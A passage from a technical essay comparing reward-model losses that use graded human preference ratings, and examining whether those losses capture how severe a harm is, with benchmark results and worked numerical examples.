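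Their theory assumes that the numbers, averaged over annotators, equal the share of people who prefer the answer. They then prove that ratings and plain choices give every reward model the same expected loss, so with unlimited data both would lead to the same reward gaps. Ratings help because each one is less noisy than a plain choice. Suppose 80% of people prefer an answer. A plain choice is recorded as 1 or 0, with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If annotators can also answer "same", recorded as 0.5, they could reach the same average by choosing "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time. The standard deviation would then be about 0.24.

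In Liu and colleagues' experiments, finer rating scales produced more accurate reward models, and so did including some tied pairs. Many developers discard such data. Liu and colleagues report that Meta collected four levels of preference for Llama 3, then treated the top two as identical and dropped the rest.

Soft labels can also come from votes. If three of four annotators prefer an answer, q is 0.75 and the best gap is 1.10, the same as for an answer that one annotator rated slightly better. Fang and colleagues point out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

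### Learned thresholds

Margins, weights and soft labels all require the developer to decide how far apart the ratings are. Afsharrad and colleagues learn the distances from the data, using ordinal regression, the standard statistical approach to ordered categories. Their ratings run from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better), with 0 for answers that are about equal. Three thresholds, ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃, divide the positive gaps into levels, and in the symmetric version their negatives divide the negative gaps. The probability of a positive rating k follows the ordered logit model:

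P(rating = k) = σ(Δ − ζ_k) − σ(Δ − ζ_(k+1))

The top rating has no higher threshold, so its second term is 0. The probability of a rating of 0 is σ(ζ₁ − Δ) − σ(−ζ₁ − Δ). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rating the annotator gave.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the gap between the good fever answer and the cold bath is 2:

| Rating of the good answer | Probability |
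|---|---|
| Much better | 26.9% |
| Better | 35.4% |
| Slightly better | 19.5% |
| About equal | 10.7% |
| Worse, by any amount | 7.6% |

If the annotator chose "better", the loss is −log 0.354, or about 1.04. This loss is lowest at a gap of 2.25, halfway between the thresholds of 1.5 and 3. For "slightly better", the loss is lowest at a gap of 1. With both ratings, the loss therefore increases when the gap is too large or too small, as it does with soft labels.

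For "much better", the loss is −log σ(Δ − 3), which is the margin loss with a margin of 3. In that category, ordinal regression amounts to a margin whose size the model learns, so the loss still sets no upper limit on the gap. It also remains shift-invariant.

A problem with learning the thresholds is that the model can lower its loss by scaling up the gaps and thresholds together. In the example, a gap of 2.25 gives the rating "better" a probability of 36%. Doubling the gap and all the thresholds raises this to 64%, and multiplying them by ten instead raises it to 99.9%. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair's gap lies between the right thresholds, scaling up all the gaps and thresholds always lowers the loss, which approaches 0 as the scale grows, so no finite solution is best. Conflicting ratings would stop the growth, because a gap on the wrong side of a threshold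 adds more loss as the scale increases, but a large network can often fit nearly all of its training data.

Their remedy is to add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss. Without this penalty, both thresholds and rewards kept growing throughout training. With λ = 1 the thresholds settled quickly, and with λ = 0.1 they moved in sudden jumps before settling. The penalty stabilizes training, but it also makes the size of the reward gaps depend partly on λ, which a developer chooses for convenience. A developer who changes λ may also have to adjust β, since the policy depends on the gaps divided by β.

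### One dataset, three losses

Wang and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, compared the ordinary, margin and scaled losses on the same data. They used HelpSteer2, which contains pairs of answers to general requests, each pair rated by three to five annotators. They averaged the three most similar ratings for each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those ratings differed widely and the 22% that averaged out to no preference, which left 6,766 pairs for training. The margins were 1, 2 and 3, and so were the weights in the scaled loss. They trained one set of reward models starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and another starting from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings of single answers.

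| RewardBench score | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from Llama, overall | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Starting from Llama, safety only | 90.5 | 94.6 | 93.2 |
| Starting from the helpfulness model, overall | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Starting from the helpfulness model, safety only | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.3 |

The scaled loss had the best overall score from both starting points and was the only one to improve on the helpfulness model's own score of 93.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the margin can disturb predictions that are already correct. For example, if annotators rate an answer much better and the model scores it 1 point higher, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. Wang's team also expects the scaled loss to be less affected by labelling errors, since annotators probably make more mistakes on slight preferences, which it weights least.

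But the differences are small. A score of 92% on RewardBench's 2,985 tasks has a standard error of about half a point, though comparisons between models on the same tasks are more precise. The researchers also used RewardBench to pick the checkpoint they reported for each loss. When they removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench and retrained the model that had scored 93.7, its score fell to 93.3.

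Data preparation mattered about as much as the loss function. Keeping the pairs with widely differing ratings lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7. Also averaging all the ratings, instead of only the three most similar, lowered it further to 92.3.

Any advantage disappeared when they trained language models with DPO versions of the three losses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the ordinary, margin and scaled versions scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, the scores were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9.

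The scaled loss also leaves the zero point of the rewards undetermined. Wang and colleagues built their best model by extrapolating the weights of the 93.7 model. Its rewards for RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the preferred one as the rejected one. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against filtering data by a fixed cut-off on such scores.

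### Six settings, six losses

Afsharrad and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2026. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B on HelpSteer2 and on its successor, HelpSteer3. Besides symmetric thresholds, they tested a version that learned the negative thresholds separately, and an "all-threshold" loss that adds up one penalty per threshold. The table gives RewardBench averages for symmetric thresholds and the three older ways of using ratings:

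| Base model and data | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Symmetric thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 | 0.843 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 0.749 | 0.800 | 0.694 | 0.779 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.807 | 0.768 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.807 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 0.727 | 0.756 | 0.699 | 0.749 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.764 |

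Symmetric thresholds scored highest in three settings, scaling in both Mistral settings, and soft labels in one. Averaged over all six settings, symmetric thresholds scored 0.785, scaling 0.768, the margin 0.754 and soft labels 0.738.

The researchers also used RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors and judge content regardless of style. Symmetric thresholds had the highest total score in four of the six settings. But on Llama with HelpSteer2, they scored slightly below the margin, at 0.651 against 0.657, although they had led it by 4.1 points on RewardBench. Scaling beat the margin in five of six settings on RewardBench, in line with Wang and colleagues' result, but in only two of six on RM-Bench.

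Afsharrad and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, so much of this variation could be noise. Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much. They moved between 25% and 100% of the HelpSteer2 ratings up or down by one level and retrained the Llama model with symmetric thresholds. Its RewardBench average ranged from 0.808 to 0.846 and was highest when they altered every rating. They describe these scores as not meaningfully different from the original 0.843. By that standard, a difference of up to 3.8 points may mean little, and symmetric thresholds differ from the best of the three older methods by less than that in four of the six settings.

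The thresholds may also have been better tuned. Afsharrad and colleagues chose λ separately for each model and dataset, but they don't describe a similar search for the margins, weights or soft-label probabilities.

A larger omission is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which has no row in their main results. Those results compare ways of using ratings with one another, but don't show whether any of them beats ignoring the ratings. The only direct comparison uses Llama and HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, the model trained with symmetric thresholds made 282 errors, while the model trained with the ordinary loss made 433, and its errors were larger on average.

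### Predicting the rating

A model with thresholds can also predict how strongly an annotator would prefer an answer, which the usual accuracy measure doesn't capture. Afsharrad and colleagues report that, on validation pairs from HelpSteer3, the Llama model with symmetric thresholds predicted the exact rating about 55% of the time and came within one level about 85% of the time. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the figures for a model of the same kind were only 29.7% and 72.5%. The paper's main discussion gives the higher figures without naming the dataset.

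The lower figures are only moderately better than a constant guess. Wang and colleagues found no overall preference in about 22% of HelpSteer2 pairs and a slight one in another 33%. If the test pairs have the same mix, a model that always predicted "about equal" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one level 55% of the time. The Llama model did much better on its training pairs, getting 60.2% exactly right, so it had partly memorised the ratings.

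Afsharrad and colleagues also asked whether a developer could train with one of the older losses and add thresholds afterwards:

| HelpSteer2 test pairs | Exact rating | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft labels, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Symmetric thresholds, learned jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% |

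They conclude that the model has to learn the thresholds and the rewards together. But all three of the other models did worse than the constant guess, which suggests a problem with how the thresholds were added. They fitted the thresholds to the training pairs after five passes through the data, and Wang and colleagues had found that more than one pass over nearly the same pairs caused overfitting. The reward gaps were probably much wider on training pairs than on new ones, so the thresholds would have been too far apart for the test. Fitting them to held-out pairs would make the comparison fairer.

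## Do rating-based losses teach a reward model how severe a harm is?

A model that predicts annotators' ratings has learned something about how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Three tests would show whether it has also learned how much harm an answer would do:

- Does the reward gap between a good answer and a harmful one widen as the harm grows?
- Does it widen by the right amount?
- Does a policy trained on the rewards produce fewer catastrophes?

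How large a penalty should be depends on how the developer uses the rewards. If the developer uses average reward to choose which of two chatbots to release, penalties have to be proportional to harm. Suppose an answer that gives the correct dose of paracetamol but insults the parent scores 4.6 below a good one. If an answer that recommends an adult dose every hour does 1,000 times as much harm, it has to score 4,600 below the good answer.

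A KL penalty makes the requirement much weaker, because the best policy depends on the exponential of the reward gap. Cutting a bad answer's relative odds by a factor of K takes a gap of β log K, so a thousandfold cut takes 6.9β and a millionfold cut takes 13.8β. If the reference model produces both bad answers equally often, a developer who wants them to cause the same remaining harm needs to score the hourly dose only 6.9β below the rude answer. With β = 1, the hourly dose then scores 11.5 below the good answer instead of 4,600.

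With β = 0.01, as in the smaller versions of Llama 2-Chat, a gap of only 0.138 gives a millionfold cut. Almost any catastrophe the reward model ranks correctly would then disappear at the optimum. But training may stop far short of the optimum, and a small β also increases the effect of any catastrophe the reward model scores too high.

### The top of the scale

The highest rating on Meta's scale is "significantly better". An annotator might reasonably give a good answer that rating whether the alternative is the rude answer or the hourly dose. This is top-coding, as when a survey records every income above $200,000 as "$200,000 or more".

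No loss can separate two harms with identical labels. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer the good answer in both pairs and every rating is "significantly better". With a margin of 3, the reward gap that minimizes the loss is 7.6 for both pairs. It is 4.6 for both with the scaled loss, and about 2.8 with a soft label of 0.95. Raising the margin to 9.2 would give the hourly dose the gap of 13.8 needed for a millionfold cut at β = 1, but the rude answer would get the same penalty.

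Learned thresholds don't solve this either. Suppose the threshold for the top rating is 3, and 90% of annotators give that rating when the alternative is rude, compared with 99% when it is the hourly dose. The reward gaps that match these shares are 5.2 and 7.6. The difference between them reflects the log odds of annotators agreeing on the top rating, and that agreement can stay the same however much worse the harm gets.

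Comparing the two bad answers directly can help. Suppose annotators also rate the rude answer "significantly better" than the hourly dose, again with 1% dissent. With a margin of 3 and equal numbers of labels for the three pairs, the loss is lowest when the rude answer scores about 6.9 below the good answer and the hourly dose scores about 13.8 below the good answer. That would be enough at β = 1, but the scores would be the same if the hourly dose were replaced with harmless gibberish that annotators liked much less than the rude answer.

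### Strength and severity

Preference strength measures how much better one answer is than another, so it doesn't show how severe the harm from either could be. If one answer to the egg question is a full recipe and the other is blank, annotators will rate the recipe significantly better, even though the blank answer harms nobody. If one fever answer recommends an adult dose every hour and another every 65 minutes, annotators may rate them about equal, even though both could kill the child.

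A wider rating scale would reduce top-coding but would not fix this problem. Even a perfect measure of preference strength would penalize the blank answer heavily and record almost nothing about the danger when both answers are lethal.

### Smaller errors or a smaller unit?

A 2026 result suggests that ratings prevent the worst mistakes. Afsharrad and colleagues measured, on RewardBench pairs that their models ordered wrongly, how far the rejected answer scored above the preferred one. The mean error was 3.827 with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and 0.501 with symmetric thresholds, which is 87% lower. The largest errors were about 20 with the ordinary loss and at most 2.5 with thresholds. The paper concludes that the model with thresholds makes its mistakes on ambiguous pairs, with low confidence.

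However, these are raw reward differences, and the paper's appendix describes no step that puts the two models on a common scale. The penalty on the thresholds also limits the rewards, and in a related experiment it kept them roughly between −2 and 2 on evaluation data. The ordinary loss has no such penalty, so its reward gaps could keep widening over eight passes through the data.

Dividing all of the ordinary model's rewards by 7.64 would reduce its mean error to 0.501 without changing the order of any two answers. Its largest errors would fall from 20 to about 2.6, almost the same as the other model's. A difference in units could therefore explain nearly all of the 87%. The fall in the number of errors, from 433 to 282, is the stronger result because a difference in units can't explain it.

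A fairer comparison would divide each model's errors by its average gap over all the test pairs. Even then, a small error could be dangerous. Scoring the hourly dose 0.1 above the right dose would count as a much smaller error than scoring a dull poem 2 points above a lively one.

### Training on an order of harms

Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, add information about severity to the training data. Their model reads a conversation and a written safety policy, and its reward is the log odds that the last answer is safe under that policy. To create training pairs, they take these steps:

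1. A language model lists types of violation within a category, such as "severed body parts" under violence, and sorts them by severity.
2. A language model writes a series of policies. The most lenient bans only the worst type, and each stricter one also bans the next worst.
3. A classifier checks each pair of policies on real conversations. The researchers keep a pair only if the stricter policy reliably flags what the lenient one flags.
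4. The reward model learns, with a margin, that the same answer is safer under the lenient policy than under the strict one. (The formula in the paper has the two policies the other way round, which looks like a misprint.)

The table shows how often the model ordered pairs correctly. The first two datasets contain pairs made with this procedure, and the third contains human judgements of which answer is safer.

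| Test data | Llama Guard 3 | New model without severity pairs | With severity pairs | With severity pairs and invented categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 65.1% | 58.3% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| WildGuardMix | 53.2% | 57.4% | 65.7% | 64.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 59.4% | 66.1% | 76.6% | 76.3% |

The severity pairs clearly helped, but Jiang and colleagues point out that the first two tests measure whether the model learned the intended order, not whether it generalises to pairs made in another way. When they checked 100 pairs of policies by hand, 85 matched the intended order. The gain on Safe RLHF is better evidence of generalisation, although those labels also record only which answer is safer.

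The method teaches the reward model which harms are worse, but not by how much, because the margin is the same for every pair of policies, whether the extra ban covers a slightly milder harm or a far milder one. The reward also measures how likely an answer is to break a policy, so a small but obvious violation can score lower than a subtle and deadly one.

### Datasets that grade harm

Some datasets grade each answer's harm directly. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, labelled 265,000 question-answer pairs, and gave the unsafe ones one of three levels:

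- Minor harm causes slight discomfort or has a limited social impact, and people can deal with it themselves.
- Moderate harm can injure or even kill individuals, and requires help from professionals or the government.
- Severe harm affects groups, for example through mass casualties, and requires a national or international response.

The cold bath would probably count as minor. The hourly dose would count as moderate, even if it killed the child, because it harms only one person. The scale also has no level above "severe", which covers both serious illness across a large city and a global pandemic.

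The cost model trained on this dataset learns from comparisons of which answer is more harmful and from labels of harmful or harmless, as in Safe RLHF, and doesn't use the severity levels. Its average scores still followed people's safety grades, and a cost of zero fell near the border between the grades for safe and unsafe answers. A reward or cost model can therefore learn, roughly, to give worse answers worse scores without severity ratings. But the scores varied considerably within each grade, and an average trend doesn't show that they are spaced correctly.

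Ji and colleagues used the severity levels to train a separate classifier, which correctly identified 47% of minor cases, 85% of moderate ones and 64% of severe ones.

Later work has often merged the severity levels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reduces them to two classes for training reward models. *BSO* (2026) describes a version of DPO with a safety margin that applies only when one answer is safe and the other unsafe, so a mild violation and a severe one get the same margin when compared with a safe answer.

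In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models' hidden states contain information about severity levels. They froze each model and trained a small classifier on its last hidden state. In their harder test, which merged moderate and severe harm, the classifier was right 87.3% of the time for one 8-billion-parameter reward model but 48.0% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Llama-2-13B-Chat, a chatbot and not a reward model, reached 73.1%, so much of this information can come from earlier training. The classifier also learns its own weights, so high accuracy doesn't show that the reward itself depends on severity.

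Newer datasets use finer scales. *MME-Safety* (2026), which covers prompts with images, has GPT-4o rate harm from 0 to 10, where 7 to 10 means lethal or catastrophic consequences. *CAPSafe* (2026) averages two language models' 1-to-10 ratings of hazards for robots and groups them into four degrees of severity. People agreed with the order of the degrees in 28 of 30 pairs.

These checks also concern order. If a developer used such ratings directly as penalties, the worst catastrophe would count at most ten times as much as the mildest harm. A scale on which each point meant ten times as much harm would work well for a policy trained with a KL penalty of weight β, because subtracting 2.3β from the reward for each point would then make each harm rarer in proportion to its size. Neither dataset defines its points this way.

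Developers can also ask annotators for the reason behind a choice. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), people compare two clips of a simulated car and say why they prefer one. The most serious reason determines a soft label, so a crash overrides any difference in speed. Suppose the label is 0.99 for a crash and 0.8 for driving on the grass. The reward gaps that minimize the loss are then 4.6 and 1.4, even if annotators all agree on both comparisons. Severity affects the gap directly, but the developer has to choose the label values.

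### What ranking accuracy misses

Ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, can't detect wrong distances between scores. A model that scores the good answer, the rude answer and the hourly dose 0, −1 and −1.1 gets 100%, and so does one that scores them 0, −1 and −1,000. Accuracy also counts every error equally, whether the model wrongly prefers an answer with a typo or one that recommends an overdose.

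Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, propose a measure that also depends on the policy, called harm-aware ranking accuracy. "Harm" here means harm to training. A pair counts as correct if the rejected answer scores below the preferred one or below the policy's average reward for that prompt. Suppose the average is 1, and the reward model scores the cold bath −3 and the hourly dose −2. This pair is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under the new measure, because training will generally make both answers rarer.

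Some scoring errors can even help training. If the policy often writes a mediocre answer, such as "rest and drink water", a moderately high score can keep it writing that answer for a long time. Scoring that answer too low can push the policy towards the good answer sooner.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, and used another reward model as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

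The experiment provides little evidence about catastrophes, because the theory limits true rewards to between −1 and 1. The worst possible answer is therefore at most 2 points below the best. The theory also treats errors on very rare answers as benign because they hardly change the policy. But two policies that differ by 0.001 in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any set of answers) could differ by one overdose per 1,000 answers. A measure of severity would have to weight each error by both the harm the answer would do and how often the policy might write it.

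### Counting catastrophes after training

There is no known test of whether policies trained with rating-based losses produce fewer catastrophes. Jiang and colleagues trained policies with their reward model but reported average scores. With one of their two training methods, the policies were more helpful in all five settings than those trained with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the judge, but had lower average safety scores. These averages don't show whether their violations were milder or more serious.

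The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's training method for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. Borderline violations get an intermediate safety score, while severe or definite ones get 0. In a controlled experiment, the unsafe answers that remained after this training were less severe than those from a model trained to refuse. But the two methods also used different example answers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of grading violations.

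The graded score also cannot go below zero. An answer that could kill one person and an answer that could kill thousands both get a reward of 0 if the safety model classifies both as severe. A safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0 also gets a reward of 0.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, a form of RLHF that maximises the average reward of the lowest-scoring fraction of answers. This works only if the reward model scores catastrophic answers low enough to fall in that fraction. If 2% of a policy's answers are rude and score −7, and 0.1% recommend the hourly dose and score −6.9, the lowest-scoring 1% contains only rude answers.

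In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's, and can give extra weight to the highest costs. However, they train the cost model with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which leaves an arbitrary offset in each prompt's costs. The highest costs may therefore come from prompts with high offsets instead of from the most harmful answers.

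On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two policies gave the less harmful answer. The version that considered only the highest costs won 28.6% of comparisons with ordinary Safe RLHF, lost 24.9% and tied the rest. The win and loss rates varied by about 7 points between training runs, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. A policy could also win more comparisons by being slightly safer on most prompts while producing more catastrophes on a few.

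Language models respond to severity to some extent. In *ManagerBench* (2025), they avoided harm more often in scenarios that people rated as more harmful, though many still did poorly on those scenarios. The benchmark doesn't compare training losses, so it can't show whether rating-based losses contributed.

Testing the rate of catastrophic answers directly would take many answers. If n independent answers contain no catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. OpenAI's evaluation used about 9,000 prompts with four answers each, so even if all the answers were independent and none were catastrophic, it could only show that the rate was below about 1 in 12,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million answers. Prompts designed to provoke catastrophes would reduce the number of answers needed, but the measured rate would then apply only to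 such prompts.
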